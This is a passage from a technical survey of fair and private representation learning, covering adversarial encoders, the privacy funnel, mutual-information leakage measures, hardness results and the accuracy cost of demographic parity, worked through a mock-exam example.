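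Unlike differential privacy's guarantee, this one holds only on average and only for attributes chosen in advance. If people later consider another attribute sensitive, data already released may no longer be safe. But differential privacy alone needs so much noise to stop inference attacks that the data becomes useless. Hamm therefore combines the two, and applying the filter first reduces the noise needed for a given level of differential privacy.

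*Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) also gives S to the encoder. With the lighting as an input, for example, the encoder can learn to brighten dark photographs. On the face photographs from the VFAE tests, the method recognised the person with 89% accuracy, four points more than VFAE. A classifier could still identify the lighting 57% of the time with either method, well above chance. In translation from French and German into English, hiding the source language raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 35.5 to 36.1 for French and from 27.7 to 28.1 for German. On Adult, the method's income predictions were 84.4% accurate, and a logistic regression predicted the sensitive attribute little better than always guessing the larger group would.

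### What an optimal adversary measures

The log loss gives the game an exact meaning. Suppose the encoder is fixed, and take everyone with the same value z. A share p(s | z) of them belong to group s, and the adversary assigns that group the probability q(s | z). Its average loss on these people is

−Σ_s p(s | z) log q(s | z) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The KL term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the best adversary outputs the true probabilities. Its loss, averaged over z, is then the conditional entropy H(S | Z). Since I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S | Z) and H(S) doesn't depend on the encoder, raising this loss is the same as lowering the mutual information. By the same argument, the best predictor's loss is H(Y | Z). Xie and colleagues show that when the adversary and predictor are both optimal, the encoder minimises H(Y | Z) − λ·H(S | Z).

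In the exam example with Z = X, the best adversary says that a person with X = 1 belongs to group A with probability 60%, and a person with X = 0 with probability 42%. Its loss is 0.976 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin flip, and the difference is the leak of 0.024 bits. Minimising the encoder's objective is the same as maximising I(Z;Y) − λ·I(Z;S), which makes it easy to compare encoders:

| Encoder | I(Z;Y), bits | I(Z;S), bits |
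|---|---|---|
| Releases X unchanged | 0.275 | 0.024 |
| Changes 29% of group B's zeros to ones | 0.170 | 0 |
| Releases a constant | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 1, the value Xie and colleagues used for their fairness tests, releasing X unchanged is the best of the three options. The encoder that hides S completely is best only when λ exceeds about 4.5. Even an optimal encoder can therefore leak information about S, if the penalty for the leak is small compared with the gain in accuracy. Xie and colleagues call this a competing equilibrium. When S is unrelated to Y, as with lighting and identity, the encoder can in principle hide S without losing accuracy, so the value of λ doesn't matter.

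Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, extend the result to other losses. An adversary trained on squared error learns the average of S for each z, and one trained on the share of wrong guesses learns the most likely group for each z. They state that the game enforces demographic parity for all the losses they consider, but this fails for the share of wrong guesses when the groups differ in size. Suppose 90% of people belong to group A, and Z splits everyone into two halves, one 95% A and the other 85% A. The best guess is "A" in both halves, so the adversary does no better than it would without Z, even though Z contains information about the group.

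Kairouz and colleagues used log loss in their experiments and limited how far Z could differ from X instead of naming a task. They first used artificial data from 32-dimensional normal distributions, for which they could calculate the best encoder of a given form. Against an adversary that knew the true distributions, the trained encoder came within about 0.7 percentage points of the optimum. On Adult, accuracy at predicting sex fell from 85% to 66%, the share of men in the test data, while accuracy at predicting income fell from 84.5% to about 82%. They could bring the parity gap close to zero while keeping income accuracy at or above 79%, but at a gap of 0.06, two rival methods were 2 to 2.5 points more accurate.

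### Why training falls short of the theory

All of this assumes that the adversary is optimal at each encoder update. Hamm's algorithm relies on a 1967 theorem by Danskin, which implies that the encoder's gradient can be computed with the adversary held fixed if the adversary is optimal. A suboptimal adversary gives the wrong gradient, and an adversary can be suboptimal for several reasons.

The adversary may be too simple to detect the group information in a representation. In the earlier example of two random bits that are equal in group A and different in group B, a linear adversary's weights settle at zero, so it sends the encoder no gradient. Edwards and Storkey prove that the parity gap is at most half the H-divergence, which is the largest gap that any classifier in a chosen class H achieves, but their bound covers only predictors in H. Ganin and colleagues accordingly ask that the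 adversary's class include the predictor's. The bound of Madras and colleagues covers every predictor, but *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) stresses that it needs a strong adversary. In Xie and colleagues' translation experiment, simple feedforward adversaries didn't work, and the adversary had to be a recurrent network that read the whole sentence.

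Even a large enough adversary can lag behind the encoder. Edwards and Storkey considered it unrealistic to train the adversary to its optimum after every change in the encoder, so they alternated single steps. They found that an adversary that is too good gives the encoder weak gradients, and one that is too bad gives it uninformative ones. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) adds that with alternating steps the adversary may never become good enough. Balunović and colleagues trained an adversarial encoder 100 times on their two-dimensional example, changing only the random seed, and it rarely hid the group fully even though a perfect solution exists. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce Xie and colleagues' low leakage, and suspect that the encoder and adversary got stuck in a local minimum.

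The encoder can also raise the adversary's loss by changing how Z encodes information about S, without removing any of it. Suppose that in the exam example the adversary has learned to guess "A" when Z = 1, and the encoder switches from Z = X to Z = 1 − X. The adversary's accuracy drops from 59% to 41%, and its loss rises from 0.976 to 1.072 bits, which is higher than if Z contained no information about S. Yet Z still contains just as much information about S as before. Once the adversary adapts, the encoder can switch back, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) warns that such cycles can occur however large the adversary is, and even if it trains to convergence before each of the encoder's steps.

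*Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes* (2018) describes an experiment that fits this account. The researchers trained a network on a physics task with biased data, while an adversary was trained to predict local stability, a misleading cue, from the network's representation. After 120 passes through the data, they froze the network and continued training the adversary. Its performance recovered to the level it would have reached if the network had never been trained to hide the cue. The network still improved at its main task, probably because its own final layers couldn't rely on the shifting cue either. This may be good enough for robustness, but it doesn't prevent a vendor who receives the finished representation from recovering the cue.

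An encoder can also fool an adversary by changing the scale of its representation. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* reports training a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on a finished representation. The classifier couldn't predict S at all, but it could after standard scaling, which shifts and stretches each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1. The exam example suggests one way this could happen. If the encoder releases X/1000, the leak is the same, but an adversary's weight has to be a thousand times larger to use it. Under plain gradient descent, the gradient on that weight is also a thousand times smaller, so the adversary's predictions at first change about a million times more slowly.

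### Repairs

Some fixes try to keep the encoder and the adversary in balance. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above about 90% and pausing the encoder when that accuracy fell below about 60%, which sometimes helped. Other fixes train several adversaries from different starting points, so that they are less likely to miss the same leak. Elazar and Goldberg found in 2018 that text representations still leaked information even with several adversaries.

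*Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) starts with an accurate model and trains only a correction to that model against the adversary. The paper tests this method on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, running each setting five times to see how much the results vary. According to the paper, the correction keeps the model near a good solution and discourages jumps between local minima. This addresses unstable accuracy but doesn't strengthen the adversary.

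Changing the encoder's goal can remove the reward for switching. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) trains the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's output instead of the adversary's loss. In the exam example, replacing X by 1 − X no longer helps, because the adversary's probabilities stay just as far from 50%. But an adversary that has learned nothing also outputs 50%, so this goal still depends on a competent adversary.

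In *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019), Feng, Yang and colleagues replace the adversary's classifier with a critic that gives each z a score. The critic maximises the difference between the groups' average scores, subject to a limit on how fast the score can change with z. The maximum is the Wasserstein (or Earthmover) distance. They chose this distance partly because earlier work on image generation had found it more stable to train with. They also cite Beutel and colleagues' finding that Edwards and Storkey's method can be unstable when the groups differ in size. On four datasets, predictions from their representations were fairer than those from the original attributes.

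Feng and colleagues also claim that no classifier can then predict S better than random guessing, which is true only if the distance is exactly zero. The distance is 0.18 for X in the exam example and 0.00018 for X/1000, although both reveal the same amount about S. Their critic was linear, so it missed the same differences as MMD with a linear kernel.

The most direct cure for a lagging adversary is to choose one whose optimum has a formula. *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts S from an example's similarity to every other example in the batch. For n examples with centred attribute values s and a matrix K of kernel similarities, the adversary's lowest regularised squared error is

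γ·sᵀ(K + nγI)⁻¹s

where I is the identity matrix and γ penalises functions that are too complicated. The encoder can differentiate this expression directly, so the adversary needs no training steps and is always at its best for the current batch. The paper argues that such adversaries can also be stronger than the shallow networks many other methods use. An earlier paper, *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (2019), puts the kernel in the encoder and solves for a linear predictor on top of Z, which makes the game simple enough to study its global optimum. A linear adversary, though, misses the two random bits just as before.

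A Gaussian kernel can detect the bits, but because its width is fixed, the encoder can still evade it by shrinking Z. If Z is X/1000 and the kernel's width suits distances near 1, every entry of K is almost 1, and the adversary's best regularised prediction is close to one half for everyone. The formula guarantees the best adversary only for the chosen kernel and γ, but a vendor can rescale Z and use a different classifier.

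## The privacy funnel and other information-theoretic formulations

An encoder trained against one family of adversaries is protected only against that family. Information theory makes it possible to state the problem without mentioning a classifier. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, consider a user who wants to share data X with an analyst in return for some service. X is correlated with something private, S, so the user releases a distorted version Z. The privacy funnel is the problem of choosing the map from X to Z:

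minimise I(S;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≥ R

The map from X to Z is a table of probabilities P(z | x), and R is the minimum information about X that Z must keep. The map receives only X, so whatever Z reveals about S comes through X. Rescaling Z changes neither I(S; Z) nor I(X; Z). The privacy funnel has no outcome variable Y, so all information about X counts as useful. This suits a data owner who doesn't know what the analyst will do with Z.

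### Where the mutual information comes from

The funnel grew out of a more general framework in *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (Calmon and Fawaz, 2012). In this framework, an analyst holds a belief q about S, which assigns a probability to each possible value, and a cost function C(S, q) measures how inaccurate the belief is. The analyst picks the belief with the lowest expected cost before seeing Z, then picks again after seeing it. The average fall in cost measures the threat to privacy.

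If the cost is the log loss, −log q(s), the average fall is I(S;Z), by the same argument as for the optimal adversary.

Calmon and Fawaz measure the damage to X as an average distortion, using any distance the user chooses, and set an upper limit on it. Makhdoumi and colleagues use log loss for the distortion as well. The distortion is then −log P(x | z), whose average is H(X | Z). Since I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z), an upper limit on the average distortion sets a lower limit on I(X;Z).

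An analyst might care about some other cost. Makhdoumi and colleagues prove that if a cost never exceeds L in absolute value, the analyst's gain from seeing Z is at most 2√2·L·√I(S;Z), with I(S;Z) in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). The proof bounds the gain by 4L times the total variation distance between the analyst's beliefs before and after the release. It then applies Pinsker's inequality, under which total variation is at most √(KL/2), and averages over Z. A small I(S;Z) therefore limits the gain under every bounded cost, but the bound is loose. In the exam example, if the cost is the chance of guessing the group wrongly, then L = 1 and the bound allows a gain of 36 percentage points, while the real gain is 9.

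### The funnel and the bottleneck

The funnel reverses an older problem, the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999. The bottleneck compresses X while keeping what X reveals about a relevant variable. With S in that role:

| | Privacy funnel | Information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Hide S | Predict S |
| I(S;Z) | Minimise | Keep above a set level |
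| I(X;Z) | Keep above a set level | Minimise |
| What Z should discard | Whatever in X reveals S | Whatever in X is irrelevant to S |

In *Bottleneck Problems*, Asoodeh and Calmon (2020) plot the information bottleneck and the privacy funnel on one graph. Each map from X to Z gives a point with coordinates I(X;Z) and I(S;Z), and the points fill a convex region. The bottleneck is the region's upper edge and the funnel is its lower edge. The height of the region at a given I(X;Z) shows how much extra information about S a poorly chosen map can reveal.

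In the exam example, a simple compromise between releasing X and releasing nothing is to release X for a randomly chosen fraction f of people and a blank symbol for the rest. Then I(X;Z) is 0.997f bits, I(S;Z) is 0.024f bits and I(Y;Z) is 0.275f bits. All three are proportional to f, so blanking out more results reduces leakage and usefulness by the same proportion.

Some maps leak slightly less than blanks do. Asoodeh and Calmon give upper and lower bounds on the leak per bit revealed about X. In this example, the upper bound is 0.0237 bits, which is the rate with blanks, and the lower bound is 0.0228 bits. A map approaches the lower bound by revealing only zeros, and only rarely. No map can therefore cut the leak by more than about 4% compared with blanks that preserve the same information about X.

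### Merging values

For larger tables, Makhdoumi and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with Z = X, so that each value of X has its own symbol.
2. Among the pairs of symbols whose merger would leave I(X;Z) at R or more, merge the pair that reduces I(S;Z) most.
3. Repeat until no such pair remains.

The algorithm makes the best merger available at each step, but the final map may not be the best overall. The map is also always deterministic, so the algorithm can't find the maps with blanks in the exam example. X has only two values there, and merging them leaves a constant, so the algorithm returns X unchanged for every R above zero.

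Suppose everyone now takes two mock exams, each as accurate as the first and independent of the other given the final outcome. X has four values, H(X) is 1.90 bits, and releasing X leaks 0.035 bits about the group. If R is at most 1.22 bits, the algorithm begins by merging "passed both" with "failed both". The merge keeps 1.22 of the 1.90 bits about X and removes the entire leak, because 68% of each group then has the merged symbol. Whoever receives Z learns only whether the two results agreed and, if not, which exam the person passed. Neither fact helps to predict who passes the final exam, so I(X;Z) can be high even when Z is useless for a particular task.

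Makhdoumi and colleagues tested the algorithm on the Adult dataset. The attributes to be released were age, gender and education, and the private ones were age and income. They also ran a version that searches for the largest leak at each level of I(X;Z), and plotted both curves. A user who considers only how much information Z preserves could get a leak of any size between the two curves.

### When zero leakage is possible

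Perfect privacy is the case I(S;Z) = 0, which for a representation is marginal invariance. Whether a Z computed from X alone can achieve it without being constant depends on simple linear algebra. After seeing z, the analyst's belief about the group is a weighted average:

P(s | z) = Σ_x P(x | z)·P(s | x)

Zero leakage requires this average to equal P(s) for every z. With one mock exam, the chance of belonging to group A is 60% if X = 1 and 42% if X = 0. The average is 50% only when the weights are 47% and 53%, the shares of ones and zeros in the whole population, so Z reveals nothing about X. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025) show in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* that the same happens whenever the matrix of probabilities P(s | x) is invertible, which makes Z useless for every task.

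With more values of X, different weights can give the same average. In general, a Z that reveals something about X and nothing about S exists exactly when the vectors P(· | x), one for each value of x, are linearly dependent. *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015) calls this condition weak independence. Two mock exams were enough because the condition always holds when X has more possible values than S.

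The Z in that case was useless for predicting Y, and more mock exams wouldn't have helped. As long as X satisfies class-conditional invariance, so does any Z computed from it, and for each value z

P(z | A) − P(z | B) = (0.6 − 0.3) × [P(z | Y = 1) − P(z | Y = 0)]

If the left side is zero, the bracket is also zero, and Z is independent of Y. A useful Z needs a different kind of feature, such as one that predicts passing within each group and is equally common in both. In *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026) therefore call perfect privacy nontrivial only if Z can be independent of S and still depend on Y.

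An encoder that also receives S can keep more information without leaking S. The earlier encoder that changes 29% of group B's zeros to ones has zero leakage and keeps 0.170 bits about Y. Calmon and Fawaz include such encoders in the framework by treating S as part of the input. The pair (X, S) has four possible values and S has only two, so the vectors must be linearly dependent.

Zamani and colleagues also let the encoder see the outcome. They rely on the functional representation lemma, which guarantees a Z that is independent of S and, together with S, determines Y. In the exam example, Z can be "high", "middle" or "low". In group A, those who pass get high or middle with equal probability, and those who fail get low. In group B, those who pass get high, and those who fail get middle with probability 3/7 and low otherwise. Each group is then 30% high, 30% middle and 40% low. This Z provides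 0.69 of the 0.99 bits needed to determine who passes, which matches an upper bound in the paper. This only works for releasing past records, since nobody knows the outcomes of new candidates.

### How hard the problems are to solve

The set of maps that the funnel's constraint permits is not convex, so a search can get stuck at a local optimum. For example, if X is binary, releasing X and releasing 1 − X both preserve all the information about X, but an encoder that averages their probability tables releases a coin flip, which preserves none. The original version by Calmon and Fawaz, which instead limits average distortion, is a convex program that standard software can solve.

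Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, show that the difficulty is not just a matter of finding a better algorithm. They start from CLIQUE, the problem of deciding whether a network contains k points that are all connected to one another. From any such network they build a joint distribution of X and S in which X is a random connection in an enlarged network. The proof uses the inequality

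I(S;Z) ≥ I(X;Z) − H(X | S)

which holds with equality when S and Z together determine X. If the original network contains a clique of size k, some map reaches equality at a lower I(X;Z) than any map could otherwise. A fast algorithm for the funnel would therefore also solve CLIQUE, for which no fast algorithm is known and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Bruno and Vaccaro also show that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always come within an error of order 1/n² of the optimum, where n is the number of values of X. For the bottleneck, the corresponding error is of order 1/n^(1+α) for any fixed α > 0. Both results concern the worst case and very small errors. With a thousand values, 1/n² is a millionth of a bit, and the result doesn't rule out a fast method that gets within a hundredth of a bit.

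Zhong and colleagues combine the two problems by maximising I(Z;Y) subject to I(X;Z) ≤ R and I(S;Z) = 0. Without the limit on I(X;Z), this is a linear program, because the distributions over X that leave the belief about S unchanged form a polytope, and only its corners need to be considered. With a tight limit, it is no longer a linear program. Their algorithm updates blocks of variables in turn while penalising disagreement between them. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, it converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be the global optimum. If S is constant, the problem is the ordinary bottleneck, so the hardness result applies here too.

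### Versions for neural networks

None of these methods works directly on photographs, because nobody can write down P(z | x) for every possible image. Variational methods use a neural network to compute the map and replace each mutual information with a bound that can be estimated from samples, such as Moyer and colleagues' upper bound on I(Z;S).

Gupta and colleagues, in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, begin by asking what such a bound buys in terms of fairness. The data-processing inequality limits I(Ŷ;S), but by itself it doesn't limit the parity gap. They prove that

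I(Z;S) ≥ g(π, Δ)

where Δ is the parity gap of any predictor built on Z, π is one group's share of the population, and g increases strictly with Δ. An upper limit on I(Z;S) is therefore an upper limit on every predictor's parity gap.

For two equally large groups, the best bound of this form is I(Z;S) ≥ 1 − h((1 + Δ)/2), where h(p) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability p. In the exam example, a leak of 0.0236 bits limits the gap to 18 percentage points, which is the gap of the predictor Ŷ = X. A small leak can seem safer than it is, because the permitted gap shrinks only with the square root of the leak. A leak of 0.01 bits still allows a gap of 12 points, and 0.001 bits allows nearly 4.

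Gupta and colleagues then make two changes to the usual objective. One is to replace I(Y;Z) with I(Y;Z | S), the information Z adds about the outcome for someone who already knows the group. This is meant to ease the conflict between predicting Y and hiding S. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund proposed a similar term at about the same time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the new term has a drawback. Suppose Z is 1 for people in group A who pass and people in group B who fail, and 0 for everyone else. Anyone who knows the group can work out the outcome from Z, but a predictor that receives only Z may learn little about it.

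Moyer and colleagues' bound uses a decoder, which is difficult to train for complicated data. Gupta and colleagues' other change is to estimate I(Z;X | S) without one. They train a function to pick out the representation of a given x from among representations of other people in the same group. The better the function does this, the larger I(Z;X | S) must be.

They compared the method with several others on Adult and on a set of about 51,000 patients, with age in nine bands as the sensitive attribute. For each representation they trained a predictor five times and recorded its average accuracy and largest parity gap. They report that their representations preserve more information at a given level of parity. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply in most experiments, though, because they gave the term I(Z;X | S) a weight of 2, which worked better, and with that weight the penalty is no longer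 an upper bound on I(Z;S).

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, use an objective close to the funnel's, with an extra term for attributes that the user wants to keep:

minimise Σ I(Z;S_i) − λ·Σ I(Z;U_j) − μ·I(Z;X)

Here the S_i are private attributes, the U_j are useful ones, and I(Z;X) covers features that nobody has labelled. PASS replaces a photograph or recording with another one, drawn at random from a fixed set of real examples. A neural network sets the probabilities so that the replacement tends to share the original's useful attributes but not its private ones. The method extends randomised response, a survey technique in which people give a false answer with a known probability. Chen and colleagues avoid adversarial training because they found that newly trained classifiers recovered much of what six adversarial methods seemed to hide.

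Estimates of mutual information are unreliable. Asoodeh and Calmon point out that the variance of popular neural estimators can grow exponentially with the true mutual information, and that the estimates may violate the data-processing inequality, which the case for protecting Z depends on.

### An average can hide a severe disclosure

I(S;Z) is an average over everyone whose data the encoder processes, so even an exact value doesn't show how much the encoder reveals about any one person. Suppose an encoder with access to S releases the group of a random 2.36% of people and a blank for everyone else. It leaks 0.0236 bits, exactly as much as releasing X. But an analyst who sees X can be at most 60% sure of anyone's group, while an analyst who sees this encoder's output knows the group of 2.36% of people with certainty.

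Calmon and Fawaz saw this problem and offered two stricter measures. Maximum information leakage is the largest value of H(S) − H(S | Z = z) for any single output z. They show that a series of convex programs can minimise it under a limit on distortion. Information privacy goes further and requires that no output change the probability of any value of S by more than a factor of e^ε in either direction:

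e^(−ε) ≤ P(s | z)/P(s) ≤ e^ε for all s and z

The measures rank encoders for the exam example quite differently:

| Encoder | Average leak, bits | Maximum leak, bits | Smallest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases X | 0.0236 | 0.027 | 0.21 |
| Releases X for 19% of people, otherwise a blank | 0.0044 | 0.027 | 0.21 |
| Flips X one time in four | 0.0059 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| Names the group of 2.36% of people, otherwise a blank | 0.0236 | 1 | None |

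The second and third encoders preserve the same amount of information about X, 0.188 bits, and the one with blanks is better by the funnel's measure. But random flips protect everyone a little, while blanks don't protect the people whose results the encoder releases. The worst case with blanks is therefore as bad as when the encoder releases everything.

Maximum information leakage can also miss a disclosure. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and some output raises a person's chance of having it to 90%. The entropy is the same at 10% and at 90%, so this output counts as leaking nothing. Under information privacy, it does count as a leak, because the probability has risen ninefold.

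Asoodeh and Calmon list further replacements for mutual information, including the probability of guessing S correctly and the χ²-information, which they value because each gives a guarantee that is easy to interpret. For instance, if the χ²-information is small enough, nobody can reconstruct any function of S well from Z. Not all of these measures address the worst case. The naming encoder raises the probability of a correct guess from 50% to only 51%, while releasing X raises it to 59%, so the encoder looks safer by that measure. It arguably is safer for fairness, since its largest possible parity gap is 2.4 points instead of 18, but probably not for the privacy of the people it exposes.

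Differential privacy is also a worst-case guarantee, but it limits the effect of one person's data: changing one entry in a database can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. Calmon and Fawaz prove that, however small ε is, a differentially private release can leak any number of bits about the data. Their example is a count with random noise added. Suppose 100,000 people form 1,000 blocks of 100, everyone in a block gives the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and every possible total is equally likely. With ε = 0.1, the noise is usually around 10, so an analyst who rounds the published count to the nearest hundred recovers the true count more than 99% of the time and learns at least 8.9 bits. If the analyst also knows the order in which blocks say yes as the total rises, the true count reveals everyone's answer.

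A defender of differential privacy could reply that the analyst learned all this from the correlations between people, and that changing any one person's entry would barely have affected the published count. Information privacy rules out such a leak, and Calmon and Fawaz show that it implies differential privacy with parameter 2ε. However, they call the definition unwieldy, and both it and the funnel require the data owner to know the joint distribution of S and X. Differential privacy doesn't require this, and neither does its local version, which compares any two values of a single person's data. Flipping X one time in four satisfies the local version with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, whatever the base rates are. The encoder with blanks doesn't satisfy it for any ε, because a released 1 rules out X = 0.

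## The accuracy cost of independence when groups differ in outcomes

Kernels, adversaries and information measures differ in how thoroughly they remove S, but they all meet the same limit when base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon prove that if a predictor satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the base rates:

Err_A + Err_B ≥ |P(Y = 1 | A) − P(Y = 1 | B)|

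The proof takes three steps.

1. Within a group, the share of positive predictions can differ from the share of positive outcomes only through errors, and each error shifts it by one person. So |P(Y = 1 | A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A)| ≤ Err_A, and likewise for B.
2. Under parity, both groups have the same share of positive predictions, r.
3. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two base rates is at most the distance from the first to r plus the distance from r to the second. By step 1, these are at most Err_A and Err_B.

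In the exam example the base rates are 60% and 30%, so the two groups' error rates add up to at least 30 points, and at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. This holds even for a predictor that knows in advance who will pass. Such a predictor could accept 45% of each group and be wrong about 15% of each, or accept 60% of each and make no errors in A but be wrong about 30% of B. In both cases the error rates add up to exactly 30 points, so the bound can't be raised.

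Parity reduces accuracy more when the feature is weak. Using X as the prediction gives an error rate of 20% in each group, or 40 points in total, but violates parity. A predictor whose only input is X must ignore X to satisfy parity. The most accurate such predictor rejects everyone, with error rates of 60% in A and 30% in B. An encoder that also takes the group as input can change 32% of group A's ones to zeros, so that Z is 1 for 38% of each group. The error rates are then 33% in A and 20% in B, and their total of 53 points is the lowest possible under parity with this feature.

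The bound gives both groups equal weight, whereas overall error weights them by size. If group B made up only 5% of the candidates, the predictor with access to the true outcomes that accepts 60% of each group would have an overall error of 1.5%, despite misclassifying 30% of group B. Training for low overall error therefore favours putting the errors in the smaller group.

The proof does not refer to the representation Z. An anonymous reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS objected in published comments (2019) that the bounds "are not really about representation learning" and that Menon and Williamson had already quantified the trade-off. The first objection is fair, but it also means that the limit applies to any method of achieving parity, including quotas. The limit does not apply to class-conditional methods, because a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds. Domain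 adaptation has an analogous bound.

### Approximate parity and equal accuracy

If the groups' rates of positive predictions differ by a gap Δ, the path in step 3 has an extra leg of length Δ, and the bound becomes

Err_A + Err_B ≥ (difference in base rates) − Δ

For Ŷ = X in the exam example, Δ is 18 points and the bound falls to 12, far below the actual error of 40. Δ can't exceed the total variation distance between the groups' representations, so if an encoder reduces this distance to 0.09, every predictor that uses its representations has at least 21 points of error. Allowing a larger gap lowers the bound but doesn't by itself improve the predictions.

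Zhao and Gordon also prove a positive result about accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in the two groups. The difference in error rates is at most the sum of three terms:

- the noise in each group, meaning the error of the best possible predictor for that group, added over the groups;
- the total variation distance between the groups' representations;
- the share of cases in which the two groups' best predictors disagree.

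Hiding S shrinks the second term. If outcomes contain no noise and the same rule is best for both groups, this is enough to make their error rates nearly equal.

These conditions conflict with unequal base rates. If Z has the same distribution in both groups and one rule predicts Y perfectly from it, both groups must have the same base rate. More generally, the three terms always add up to at least the difference in base rates, which we can show by applying one group's best predictor to both groups and using the lower bound. So in the exam example, the theorem can never guarantee that the error rates are within 30 points of each other.

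Zhao and Gordon tested both results on the Adult dataset, using a network with three hidden layers and an adversary trained to predict sex from the last of them. The base rates for men and women differ by 0.197, which gives the lower bounds in the table.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Lower bound on the sum | Difference in group errors | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
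| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.008 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.007 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.084 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.165 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.169 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

Most of the parity gap could be removed with little loss of accuracy. A weight of 5 reduced the gap by 16 points and raised overall error by only 0.9 points. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and removed only another 0.4 points of the gap. At that weight, the network misclassified 12.4% of women, slightly more than the 11.3% it would have misclassified by predicting a low income for every woman.

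The support for accuracy parity is weaker. The difference in error between groups fell only from 0.115 to 0.106 and then rose to 0.112, though Zhao and Gordon describe it as gradually decreasing.

### The price of not trusting the user

The bound applies to any fair decision. Enforcing fairness through a representation can cost something more, which McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, call the cost of mistrust. Their scheme adds a regulator to Dwork and colleagues' data owner and vendor, who might be a credit bureau and a bank. A trusted bank could receive X itself and choose the decisions that minimise

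R_YS = R_Y − λ·R_S

R_Y is the weighted error rate of the decision as a prediction of Y, and R_S is its weighted error rate as a guess at the group. The best rule accepts a person with features x when

P(Y = 1 | x) − c_Y > λ·[P(S = 1 | x) − c_S]

where c_Y and c_S set the weights on the two kinds of error. The more strongly x points to the group S = 1, the better the person's prospects have to be. The cost of mistrust is the lowest R_YS that a user can reach with Z, minus the lowest with X. It is zero exactly when the encoder merges only people about whom the trusted bank would have made the same decision.

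Suppose that in the exam example S = 1 stands for group A, c_Y and c_S are both one half, and the encoder releases a constant. With λ = 1, a trusted user would accept everyone with X = 1, while a user who sees only the constant does best by rejecting everyone. The lost accuracy adds 0.125 to R_YS and the gain in fairness subtracts 0.045, so the cost of mistrust is 0.080. With λ = 3, the trusted user would also reject everyone, so the cost of mistrust is zero.

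In return, the data owner gets a guarantee about every later user. McNamara and colleagues extend the guarantee from the difference between acceptance rates to their ratio, which matters for the 80 percent rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. If η is the highest probability of belonging to group A that any value of Z implies, then

P(Ŷ = 1 | B) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A) ≥ P(A)·(1 − η) / (P(B)·η)

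For Z = X this guarantees a ratio of only 68%, which is the ratio at a firm that hires exactly the people with X = 1. Flipping X one time in four raises the guarantee to 83%. A small parity gap doesn't guarantee a high ratio. The encoder that reveals the group of 2.36% of people allows a gap of at most 2.4 points, but a firm that hires only people revealed to be in A hires nobody from B.

McNamara and colleagues tested their encoder on Adult and on 7,214 records of criminal offences from Broward County, Florida, where the task was to predict reoffending while hiding whether a person was African-American. As they put more weight on hiding S, prediction errors rose only slightly and the cost of mistrust increased. In *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* (2019), the same three researchers attribute the benefits of fair representations to the limits they place on adversarial users,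 and the costs to placing those limits on everyone else.

### The region of possible representations

Error bounds describe what no predictor can do, but a data owner also needs to know which combinations of accuracy and invariance are possible. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, use a graph like Asoodeh and Calmon's, with I(Y;Z) in place of I(X;Z). The best corner has high I(Y;Z) and zero I(S;Z). If X determines both Y and S, the two ends of the frontier have simple formulas:

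- With no leakage, the most information Z can keep about Y is H(Y) − δ·H(S), where δ is the difference in base rates.
- If Z keeps everything about Y, the least it can leak is I(S;Y).

The second formula follows from the data-processing inequality, and Z = Y achieves it. For the first, suppose Z is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently of the group, and a person passes when Z is below their group's base rate. In the exam example, everyone with Z below 0.3 passes and everyone with Z above 0.6 fails. Between 0.3 and 0.6, only members of A pass, so predicting the outcome means guessing the group, and Z contains no information about the group. The remaining uncertainty about Y is therefore 0.3 × 1 bit. Zhao and colleagues prove that no other Z without leakage can do better, because the outcomes of the two groups must differ in this way for at least 30% of the population.

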